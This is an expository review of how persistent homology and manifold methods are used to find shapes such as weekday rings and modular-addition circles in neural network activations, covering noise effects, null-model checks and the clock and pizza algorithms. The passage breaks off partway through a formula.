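# What topological and manifold methods have revealed about learned representations

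## What it means to find a shape in a network's activations

Topological and manifold methods describe the shape a dataset forms when each item is treated as a point in space. Researchers apply them to neural networks, the layered numerical programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, because a network's inner workings consist of very long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye. If the lists for related inputs fall along a line, around a ring or into separate clumps, the arrangement may be a clue to what the network has learned. In the best-known case, the days of the week form a ring, in calendar order, inside several language models. Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

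### From text to points

A neural network transforms its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list that a network holds at one layer for one input is called an activation. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. The formulas for distance and angle work the same way in 4,096 dimensions as in three.

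Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each position in the sequence its own starting vector, the embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of it that interpretability researchers still use. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the streams at other positions, and a block known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ stand for what the two parts of layer $k$ add, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

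$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Because attention moves information between positions, the vector at the word "Tuesday" holds more than the identity of that word. It may also carry information about the meeting, the speaker or the language of the sentence. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Such a rotation would change the value of coordinate 512 but preserve distances, angles and holes, which makes them reasonable things to measure.

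Finding a shape requires many activations. A researcher might write 700 sentences, 100 for each day of the week, and record the residual stream at the day's token after layer 10. If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, this gives a point cloud of 700 points in 4,096 dimensions. Different sentences or a different layer would give a different cloud and perhaps a different shape. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about how a model represents something is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place inside it, the feature and the dataset. Their argument is about straight-line representations, but it also applies to rings.

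### Manifolds, topology and geometry

A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, even if it curves overall. A short enough piece of a circle looks like a piece of a line, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold. The sphere and the torus (the surface of a doughnut) look like a plane close up, so they are two-dimensional. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at the crossing no matter how far one zooms in. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving it. A circle's intrinsic dimension is one, even though it takes a plane to contain the circle, and even if that plane lies in a 4,096-dimensional space.

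Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing, such as the number of separate pieces and the number of holes. Geometry studies distances, angles and curvature, most of which change when the shape is stretched. In the traditional example, a potter reshapes a clay coffee cup into a doughnut. The hollow for the coffee is only a dent and smooths out, while the hole through the handle remains. The cup and the doughnut are therefore topologically the same, although almost all their measurements differ.

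The distinction matters in practice. A circle stretched into a long, thin ellipse still has exactly one loop. But if the seven weekdays were spaced along it, days on opposite long sides could now lie closer together than consecutive days, and a method that detects only the loop would miss this. A flat ring, such as a metal washer, also has one piece and one hole, so counting holes cannot distinguish it from a circle. Measuring intrinsic dimension can, because the ring's width makes it two-dimensional. In a cloud of activations, that width might be noise or a second variable that nobody has thought to look for.

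A set of 700 separate points has no hole and forms no curve, so its shape is an inference about what the points would fill out if there were more of them. Persistent homology, which counts pieces and holes at every distance scale, is one way to make that inference more rigorous. This literature uses the word "manifold" more loosely than mathematics does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that their use of it is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they leave open whether real activations satisfy the strict definition.

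### Tools for looking and for intervening

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a point cloud spreads out most. It centres the cloud, takes the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly takes the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already chosen. Many published rings and curves are plots of the first two or three of these components. Such a plot is a projection, so it can misrepresent the shape. A coil seen end-on looks like a circle, and a hollow ball looks like a filled disc. The plot also leaves out low-variance directions, even when they matter. In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah cautions against dismissing the later components as noise when the early ones look clean, because the later ones may be essential to the geometry.

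A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds the results, and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Success on new examples shows that the information is present at that layer in an easily extracted form, but does not show that later layers use it. If the probe is more complex, its success may partly reflect computation done by the probe itself.

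A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, often several times bigger than the number of coordinates. One half of the SAE turns the activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero; the other half multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds up the results, $Dz$. In the standard version, training minimises

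$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength in use, which pushes most strengths to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The SAE learns its directions without concept labels, and people name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one. Because an SAE has only straight directions, it may have to use several of them to represent a curved shape.

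Patching tests whether part of an activation affects the output. For example, a researcher runs the model on "two days after Monday" and "two days after Thursday", copies part of the activation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the copied part encoded the starting day. If the answer stays Wednesday, either that part doesn't matter or the model can reach the same answer another way.

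Steering adds a vector to the activation, $h \to h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets how far to push. Researchers use it both to test whether a direction influences the model's behavior and to change that behavior. Unlike patching, which uses values from a real input, steering can put the model in a state that no input would cause. This is a particular concern with curved shapes, because moving in a straight line from a point on a ring leaves the ring. Some researchers therefore steer along the curve.

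### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes, SAEs and single-direction steering all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, an idea about how networks store information. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) separates it into two claims. The first is that each concept has its own direction, and an activation's component along that direction gives the concept's strength. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of these directions, each scaled by its concept's strength. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) combines both claims in the equation $f(x) = Az(x)$. Here $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, each column of the matrix $A$ is the direction for one concept, and $z(x)$ lists the strengths, at most $K$ of which are nonzero. $A$ can have far more columns than the activation has dimensions,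 because only a few concepts are active for any input and their directions can be nearly, rather than exactly, perpendicular. This is called superposition.

The strong version of the hypothesis covers all the features a network uses, while the weak version covers only some of them. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

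Now suppose that a model stores the day of the week as an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius $r$. The circle lies in a plane with two perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$, so the day contributes

$$r(\cos\theta \, u + \sin\theta \, v)$$

to the activation. If Monday sits at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday lie equally far along $u$, and that direction cannot tell them apart. Nor does it help to call $u$ and $v$ two separate concepts. Once the cosine is known, the sine can take at most two values, and no rotation of the axes makes the two coordinates independent. So the claim that every concept is one-dimensional fails for this model.

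The weekday circle is consistent with the claim that activations are sums of features. The weekday plane's contribution still adds to the others, although some terms in the sum need two directions where others need one. Engels and colleagues say that they dispute only the one-dimensional claim, and that such a circle is still linear in the sense of lying inside a low-dimensional flat subspace. Olah thinks additivity is what matters. The Anthropic note defines a representation as linear if features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. On the weekday circle, that means moving outward from the centre makes "Tuesday" more intense, and only a change of angle turns it into Wednesday. A linear probe for Tuesday would still work. If distance from the centre determined the day, scaling would change the meaning, which would be a serious problem for the hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues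 extend the additive view by modelling an activation as a sum of points, each on its own manifold. A single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a ray.

A sparse sum lists which directions are active but doesn't explain why they are placed where they are. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* treats the fact that the weekdays are arranged in order as more interesting than their closeness or shared subspace. Superposition alone gives no reason to expect an order.

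### Five questions to put to a shape

Reports of rings, curves and clusters differ a great deal in how much they establish. Five questions help to sort them:

1. Is the shape in the data, and not made by the method?
2. Does it follow a concept?
3. Do the points between the observed ones mean anything?
4. Does the network compute with it?
5. Does knowing it help?

Finding a shape in a network's activations can mean very different things. Suppose a researcher gives a language model sentences that each name one of the eight main compass points, such as "the wind blew from the northeast", and a PCA plot of the activations shows a ring.

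Someone who looks through several hundred plots will find a few rings by chance, so the researcher builds a null model, which is artificial data with the same overall spread but no loop. The researcher repeats the whole procedure on this data, including the search, and finds no ring. The ring is therefore a feature of the original data, but it may have nothing to do with direction. "Northeast" shares letters with both "north" and "east", and the same pattern continues around the compass, so spelling alone can arrange the names in a ring. A fairer test would use the old Mediterranean names for the winds (tramontana, greco, levante, scirocco and so on), which cover the same directions without the shared spelling.

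Even if the ring passes that test too, and the winds fall in compass order, the model may have learned only eight labels and nothing in between. A point on the arc halfway from north to northeast should mean north-northeast, but if the researcher sets the model's activations to that point, it might answer "north" half the time and "northeast" the other half, or produce nonsense. The researcher also has to pick intermediate points along the ring rather than straight across it, because the average of the activations for north and south lies at the centre, which doesn't correspond to any direction.

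Suppose a probe does read the halfway point as north-northeast. This shows what can be extracted from the activations, which Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing from what the model goes on to use. Asked which way a ship faces after turning right from north by ninety degrees, the model might rely on a memorised list of answers stored in other directions in activation space. Patching the ring from north to south would then leave the answer as "east". The Apollo Research post gives a general reason to expect such cases, which is that text contains far more structure than any current model uses, and a powerful enough method can find parts of it that the model cannot use.

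Even if patching turns "east" into "west", the practical benefit is still unclear. An overseer who wants to catch a navigation assistant before it gives a wrong heading might do just as well with an ordinary eight-way probe, or by checking the heading against a chart. Barez and colleagues note that interpretability papers often omit comparisons with such simple alternatives, and that finding and verifying a mechanism does not automatically make it possible to control the behaviour reliably.

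Answering "no" to one question also leaves the later ones open. The model could do arithmetic by moving between eight ordered points even if the gaps between them mean nothing. An arrangement the model doesn't use in its computation could still separate attacks from ordinary inputs, just as a rash identifies measles without causing it.

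## Persistent homology: how holes are counted and when the count misleads

To find a ring in a cloud of 700 activations, a method must first connect nearby points, and the result depends on the maximum distance allowed between connected points. If that distance is very small, no points connect, and if it is very large, they all do and the hole disappears. Persistent homology avoids choosing one distance by trying them all and recording the range of distances over which each hole lasts.

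### From distances to a barcode

The only input is a table of the distances between every pair of points. For a given scale $r$, the method draws an edge between any two points at distance $r$ or less, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, and does the same with tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional relatives. The result is the Vietoris–Rips complex. By the definition that Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, use, a set of points $x_0, \dots, x_k$ belongs to it exactly when

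$$d(x_i, x_j) \le r \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

As $r$ grows, the complex gains edges and triangles and never loses any. A computer can therefore add them one at a time, shortest first, and record what each one changes. A new edge either connects two separate pieces or closes a loop within one piece. A new triangle either fills a loop or completes the wall of a hollow void. The scale at which a piece or loop appears is its birth. Its death is the scale at which, for a piece, it merges with another or, for a loop, triangles fill it. The interval from birth to death is a bar. Pieces give 0-bars, loops give 1-bars, and the bars together form the barcode. The Betti numbers at scale $r$ count the bars that contain $r$, with $\beta_0$ for pieces, $\beta_1$ for loops and $\beta_2$ for voids. A circle has Betti numbers 1, 1 and 0, and a torus has 1, 2 and 1.

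Counting loops takes some care, because a network of edges contains many overlapping ones. Homology adds two loops by cancelling the edges they share, and it treats a loop as filled if it is a sum of triangle boundaries. A network with $V$ points, $E$ edges and $\beta_0$ pieces has $E - V + \beta_0$ independent loops, so

$$\beta_1 = (E - V + \beta_0) - (\text{independent loops that triangles fill}).$$

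### Seven points on a circle

Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. The distance between two days is then 0.868 if they are neighbours, 1.564 if they are two steps apart, and 1.950 if they are three steps apart. No other distances occur, so the complex changes only three times.

| Scale $r$ | Edges | Triangles | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
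| below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.950 and above | 21 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

At 0.868, six of the seven edges each merge two pieces and end a 0-bar, and the last edge closes the ring and starts the loop. The remaining 0-bar never ends, since one piece always remains. At 1.564, seven more edges appear, along with seven triangles, each made of three consecutive days. The network now has $14 - 7 + 1 = 8$ independent loops, and the triangles fill seven of them. The original ring remains because the triangles form a closed band around an empty middle. At 1.950, every pair is joined, triangles such as Monday–Wednesday–Friday stretch across the centre, and the loop dies. Its bar is 1.08 long, and its death is 2.25 times its birth.

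The scale at which a loop dies is only a rough guide to the size of the hole. *The Vietoris-Rips complexes of a circle* (Adamaszek and Adams, 2015) shows that the loop in a complete circle lasts until the scale reaches a third of the circumference, which on a circle of radius 1 is a straight-line distance of 1.732. With seven points, the loop lasts longer because seven is not divisible by three, so even the most regular triangle around the centre has one longer side.

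Once the scale is large enough to fill in the loop, the Vietoris-Rips complex of a circle takes on the topology of a three-dimensional sphere, then a five-dimensional one, and so on. A circle contains no such holes, so these are artifacts of the method. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) reports that even an arbitrarily dense, noise-free sample of a regular polygon can produce essentially any number of even-dimensional holes. A report of high-dimensional holes in activations therefore needs more scrutiny than a report of a loop.

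Papers also differ in how they measure scale. Some use the radius of a ball grown around each point. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so the seven-point loop would be born at 0.434 and die at 0.975. The ratio of death to birth is the same under either convention.

### Why stability does not protect against high-dimensional noise

Real activations never sit exactly on a circle, so it matters how the barcode responds when the points move. Chazal and colleagues prove that

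$$d_b\big(\text{barcode}(X), \text{barcode}(Y)\big) \le 2\, d_{GH}(X, Y).$$

The left side is the bottleneck distance, the largest mismatch that remains when the bars of the two barcodes are matched as well as possible. A bar may be left unmatched, which counts as a mismatch of half its length. The right side uses the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how far two sets are from having the same internal distances. If no point moves by more than $\varepsilon$, no endpoint of a matched bar moves by more than $2\varepsilon$, and only bars of length $4\varepsilon$ or less can appear or vanish. The bar for the seven-point loop therefore cannot vanish as long as each point moves by less than 0.27.

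This guarantee is weak in a high-dimensional space. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is small relative to a radius of 1, but adding it to each of 50 coordinates moves a typical point by about $0.25\sqrt{50} \approx 1.77$. The theorem still holds, but its bound is then too loose to be useful.

The effect on distances is easy to calculate. If two points start at distance $\delta$ and each receives independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $D$ dimensions, their expected squared distance becomes

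$$\delta^2 + 2\sigma^2 D.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $D = 50$, every squared distance grows by 6.25 on average. Adding the same amount to a small number and a large one brings their ratio closer to 1, so the ratio of the loop's death to its birth shrinks toward 1. The table applies this to the seven points, using expected squared distances instead of actual ones.

| Noise | Added to squared distance | Birth | Death | Death/birth |
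|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.87 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 in each of 50 dimensions | 6.25 | 2.65 | 3.17 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 in each of 4,096 dimensions | 512 | 22.64 | 22.71 | 1.003 |
| 0.01 in each of 4,096 dimensions | 0.82 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| 0.25 in only 10 of 4,096 dimensions | 1.25 | 1.42 | 2.25 | 1.59 |

Even these figures overstate how clearly the loop shows up, because actual distances vary around their expected values. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) derive a formula for this variance in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*. In the 50-dimensional case, it gives the squared distances standard deviations between about 1.4 and 1.9, while the gap between the shortest and longest squared distances is only 3.05. Some neighbouring days will therefore end up further apart than days on opposite sides of the ring, and the loop may not form at all.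 In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation rises to about 11 while the gap stays the same.

The last two rows of the table show why a large number of dimensions does not by itself hide the ring. Detection depends on the total noise variance, summed over all directions, relative to the ring's squared radius. A language model's residual stream may have thousands of dimensions, but its activations vary much more in some directions than in others. However, "noise" here includes everything that differs between the sentences apart from the day, including topic, speaker and grammar. A weekday ring can therefore be real but leave no visible bar if it accounts for a small share of the total variance.

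Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, prove a general version of this result. With the number of points fixed, the observed Vietoris–Rips barcode moves further and further from the true one as the dimension grows, while the lengths of its loop bars stay bounded. Since births grow roughly as the square root of the dimension, the death-to-birth ratio of every loop approaches 1. They propose normalised PCA as a partial remedy, which projects the points onto the leading principal components and rescales each component to the same spread. Damrich and colleagues tested this and found no consistent benefit from the rescaling. The projection helped only when the number of components was about right, and the right number is rarely known for real data.

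### Distances on a neighbour graph

Damrich and colleagues also tested when this failure begins. They sampled 1,000 points from a circle of radius 1 embedded in up to 50 dimensions and added noise with standard deviations up to 0.35. Their score for detecting a single loop is the gap between the longest and second-longest 1-bars, divided by the longest. It is near 1 when one bar is much longer than the rest and near 0 when the two longest are similar in length. They also set the score to zero if every loop's death-to-birth ratio was below 1.25. The noisy seven-point loop, with a ratio of 1.20, would fall below this threshold.

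With Euclidean distance in 50 dimensions, the score reached zero at a noise level of about 0.2. With noise fixed at 0.25, the loop was gone from about 30 dimensions upwards. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle and the hole fills early, whereas in 50 dimensions the middle stays empty and the loop disappears because all the distances have become similar.

Their remedy relies on nearest neighbours, which can remain informative after distances in general have become too similar to use. They connect each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, discard the original distances, and define new ones on the resulting graph. They prefer two distances that take all paths into account. The more obvious choice, the length of the shortest path, fails if even one stray edge creates a shortcut across the ring.

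The first, effective resistance, treats every edge of the graph as an electrical resistor. Two points are close if many short routes connect them. An equivalent definition uses a walker who moves at random along the edges. If $H_{ij}$ is the average number of steps from $i$ to $j$, the basic version is

$$\frac{H_{ij} + H_{ji}}{\text{sum of all degrees}},$$

where a point's degree is its number of edges. In large graphs this formula ends up reflecting little more than the degrees of the two points, so the researchers subtract a correction. The second, diffusion distance, starts one walker at $i$ and another at $j$, lets both take $t$ steps, and compares the probabilities of where they have ended up. A single stray edge has little influence on either distance, because few walks use it.

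Both spectral distances, named for the eigenvalues from which they can be computed (those of a matrix describing the graph), recovered the noisy circle in 50 dimensions well beyond the point where Euclidean distance failed. Damrich and colleagues compared a dozen alternatives to Euclidean distance on five artificial shapes, and the spectral distances did best on every shape except the torus. As a negative control, they were also tested on a sphere, where they correctly found no persistent loop. Spectral distances again scored highest on six datasets of gene activity in single cells, where biologists already knew which cycles to expect. One dataset, from malaria parasites, contains two known cycles, and both spectral distances found them while the ordinary correlation distance did not.

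On a torus sampled with 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance did badly. Both beat Euclidean distance again when the sample was denser. This matters for studying activations because a neighbour graph needs enough points to cover the shape, and a two-dimensional surface needs far more points than a curve. Both methods also fail when the dimension is high enough, although they work in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance. Nobody has yet proved that they overcome the problem of high dimension.

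Carrying these results over to language models poses another difficulty. For each distance and dataset, Damrich and colleagues reported the best setting of parameters such as $k$, which they could identify because they knew how many loops to look for. Someone examining a model's activations does not know this, and trying many settings until a ring appears would produce false rings. Damrich and colleagues report that the spectral methods were not very sensitive to the settings, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

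### What the 0-bars measure

Every point begins its own 0-bar at scale zero, and one bar ends each time an edge connects two separate pieces. Kruskal's algorithm builds the minimum spanning tree, the network of least total length that links all the points, by taking edges from shortest to longest and keeping only those that connect separate pieces. Those same edges end the bars, so the finite 0-bars end exactly at the tree's edge lengths. *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (Beers, Harrington and colleagues, 2024) treats this as well known, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives a short proof for use in comparing the representations of different AI models.

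*Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) states that the 0-bar deaths are the merge values of single-linkage clustering, a much older method that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest. Reporting only 0-bars is therefore a cluster analysis, even if the paper doesn't call it that.

The mean length of the finite 0-bars is therefore the length of the minimum spanning tree divided by $n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of points. For the seven weekdays it is 0.868. Seven points in a straight line, each 0.868 from the next, have the same 0-bars but no loop. The mean measures spacing and spread, so it doubles if all activations double in size, and it falls if a researcher adds more sentences of the same kind, because the points are more crowded. Individual 0-bars can still be informative, since one very long bar among short ones indicates two well-separated clusters. But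 anyone who uses the mean, or a similar average, to detect attacks or false answers should check whether the average distance between points works equally well.

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows a language model through training and compares changes in the 1-bars, which represent loops, with changes in the cloud's centre, total variance and mean pairwise distance. All of them changed sharply at the start. The simple measures then settled while the 1-bars kept changing, so the 1-bars captured something that the simple measures did not.

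Even the full barcode, including loops and voids, may not determine the arrangement of the points. Beers and colleagues study how many different point clouds share one barcode. Some clouds share theirs only with rotated, reflected or shifted copies of themselves, but this requires the edges at which bars begin and end to form a rigid framework, and many clouds don't meet that condition.

### What the short bars contain

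Early users of persistent homology treated long bars as signal and short bars as noise. That is reasonable for counting holes, but short bars also reflect local geometry. *Persistent homology detects curvature* (Bubenik, Hull and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with discs of radius 1 cut from surfaces with curvatures from $-2$ (saddle-shaped) through 0 (flat) to 2 (dome-shaped). None of the discs has a hole, so counting holes cannot distinguish them. The researchers sampled 1,000 points at a time, averaged a summary of the barcodes over repeated samples, and trained a regression model to predict the curvature. Its typical error was 0.017. When they replaced all distances with their rank order, the error rose to 0.171, still small for a range of 4.

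Part of the reason is that three points at the same fixed distance from one another form a loop that lasts longer the more positively curved the surface is, as Bubenik and colleagues prove. (The proof uses the Čech complex, a relative of the Vietoris–Rips complex that fills a triangle only when balls around all three points share a common point.) Each such loop is short-lived, and the information about curvature comes from having many of them.

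Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, repeated the curvature experiment with 500 points per disc. A model that used the lengths of all the bars predicted curvature well, while a model that used only the ten longest did worse. The ten longest bars were enough for counting holes. With them, the researchers classified point clouds from 20 shapes with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 9 holes and got good accuracy even with added noise.

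They also tested convexity, the property that a straight line between any two points of a shape stays inside it. For this they replaced the Vietoris–Rips complex with their own construction, which draws a line through the shape and adds the shape's points in order of their distance from the line. A convex shape always grows as a single piece, but a horseshoe with a line drawn across both arms begins as two. The second-longest 0-bar then shows whether the shape has a dent. Vietoris–Rips barcodes would not work here, since edges could cross the gap and join the two arms.

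Density also affects the barcode, because crowded regions produce short 0-bars and sparse regions produce longer ones. Adams and Moy (2021), in *Topology Applied to Machine Learning*, add that short bars can also reveal texture and fractal dimension. This makes barcodes more informative but harder to interpret. If a classifier trained on whole barcodes can distinguish two kinds of activations, the difference may be in density or curvature, and neither kind has to contain a loop.

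### Checks for a claimed loop

Loops appear even in random data, so finding some is not evidence of structure. *Tracking Representation Dynamics* reports about 238 loops in an unstructured Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and dimensions as its language-model activations. It is more useful to compare the longest-lived loop in the data with the longest-lived loops in a null model.

Neuroscientists have a careful version of this test. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying brain circuits and models of them, shifts each neuron's recording in time by a different amount. This removes the coordination between neurons while preserving each neuron's own pattern of activity. The software then repeats the analysis, including preprocessing, and records the longest loop. With 50 such shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a strong claim needs many more shuffles.

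Activations from separate sentences have no time order to shift. A researcher could instead shuffle each coordinate across sentences, but that destroys every correlation between coordinates, so almost any real dataset will differ from the shuffled data. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data and ranks this kind of shuffle as its weakest control. Its strictest control requires a result to beat the highest threshold from several different nulls. Shuffling positions along each principal component is better than shuffling raw coordinates because it preserves the overall spread of the cloud in every direction. The null analysis must also repeat any search over layers or projections.

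Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, propose a way to do without simulations. Across a wide range of random point clouds, they found that the death-to-birth ratios of noise loops follow one pattern. For Vietoris–Rips complexes, the chance that a noise loop has a ratio of at least $\pi$ (here a variable, not 3.14) is approximately

$$\pi^{-c},$$

where one estimates $c$ from all the loops in the barcode. This gives each loop its own p-value, which one must then correct for the number of loops. With 238 of them, an overall error rate of 5% requires a p-value below about 0.0002.

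They also tried their test on a ring with a strip cut out of it. This shape has no hole, but its points can still produce a long bar. With 1,000 points and a ring of outer radius 1, the test reliably rejected the false loop once the gap was about 0.15 wide. When the gap was very narrow, the test often accepted the loop. Days of the week arranged in a horseshoe, with Sunday near Monday but not connected to it, would pose the same problem.

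The formula is a conjecture with strong experimental support, mostly from clouds of 10,000 to a million points in a few dimensions. It failed for nearly evenly spaced points. Seven tight clusters at regular intervals in thousands of dimensions are very different from the tested cases, so simulated nulls are safer there.

The loop may also depend on a few unusual inputs, which resampling can test. The researcher should draw new sentences, preferably with new wording, and see whether the loop returns with a similar birth and death. Reusing overlapping subsets of the same 700 sentences is a weaker test, since they share the same quirks. Bobrowski and Skraba note that the standard confidence intervals from subsampling are coarse because they apply to a whole barcode at once.

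Averaging can help recover a weak loop. If a researcher averages the representations of 100 sentences about each day, the variance of independent noise falls by a factor of 100, and the ratio in the 50-dimensional example rises from 1.20 to 2.18. But only seven points remain, which makes chance loops a greater concern. Averaging also does not remove differences between days that come from something all of a day's sentences share, such as the spelling of its name.

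A loop that appears under several distances is more credible than one that needs a particular distance and a particular $k$. Euclidean distance is sensitive to the overall size of activations, cosine distance depends only on their direction, and graph distances depend on which points are neighbours. A loop may appear under only one distance for a good reason, such as high-dimensional noise that hides it when Euclidean distance is used, but the researcher should demonstrate this, for example by adding noise to a known ring of similar size. It also helps to trace which points the loop passes through. Damrich and colleagues found several long bars in their biological data whose loops were probably not the known cycles.

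Comparisons between layers or models need a common scale, because doubling every activation in a layer doubles the length of every bar without changing the shape. *Maximally Persistent Cycles in Random Geometric Complexes* (2015) recommends the ratio of death to birth because it stays the same when the points are rescaled. The ratio also guards against outliers. A few scattered points can form a wide loop with a long bar, but the loop is also born late because the points are far apart, so its ratio stays low.

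However, ratios are not comparable across all distances. Effective resistance behaves like a squared distance, and squaring all the distances turns a ratio of 1.5 into 2.25. Damrich and colleagues used the same cut-off of 1.25 for effective resistance and Euclidean distance, so the test was more lenient for effective resistance, where the cut-off was equivalent to about 1.12 on the unsquared scale. They report that taking the square root of effective resistance did not harm its performance, but a cut-off from one study should not be applied to another that uses a different distance.

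## What persistent homology has found in trained networks

Addition on a clock face, or addition modulo 12, is one of the few tasks for which it is fairly clear in advance what shape a network should learn. The expected shape is much less clear for classifiers and language models. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so the numbers wrap around and fit naturally on a circle. Researchers often train small networks on a prime modulus such as 59, where the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 58 and must return the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 59. There are only $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs, so a researcher can record the activations for every one of them.

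### Clocks, pizzas and addition modulo 59

A network trained on this task stores an embedding for each number, and the embeddings often lie on circles. Let

$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{59},$$

where the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how many times the sequence 0 to 58 winds around the circle. The number $a$ then sits at $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a)$. One network typically uses several frequencies, each in its own plane.

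Nanda, Chan and colleagues described in 2023 how one such network gets from two embeddings to their sum. By their account, which became known as the clock, the network adds the two angles with the identities

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. Computing this score requires multiplying coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$, which attention can do.

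Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens in a transformer whose attention weights are fixed at a constant value and so cannot multiply. They proposed that it averages the two embeddings instead. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock, and so does the midpoint between 11 and 3. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, exactly opposite. All three pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in. The resulting score is

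$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, whose midpoint is the centre and so indicates no answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. A pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues reduced its embeddings to one circle, and 91.4% accurate with three.

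"The Clock and the Pizza" used two main tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first measured how much the correct answer's score depends on $a-b$, as it should under the pizza formula. On a scale from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (none), the fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer 0.85. The second test compared how the output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses were almost identical in the fixed-attention network, as the pizza account predicts, and quite different in the ordinary one. The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

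By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had the expected circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve.

### One shape for two algorithms

The two accounts predict different shapes once the network has combined its inputs. If it has added the angles, the 3,481 input pairs should collapse onto 59 points on a circle. If it has averaged the embeddings, they should fill a disc. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to re-examine the dispute. It studied the two transformers, one with fixed attention and one with trainable attention, and two simpler networks without attention, one that adds the embeddings at the start and one that concatenates them.

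Their theorem starts from an empirical regularity. Before its nonlinear step, a typical first-layer neuron computes

$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R),$$

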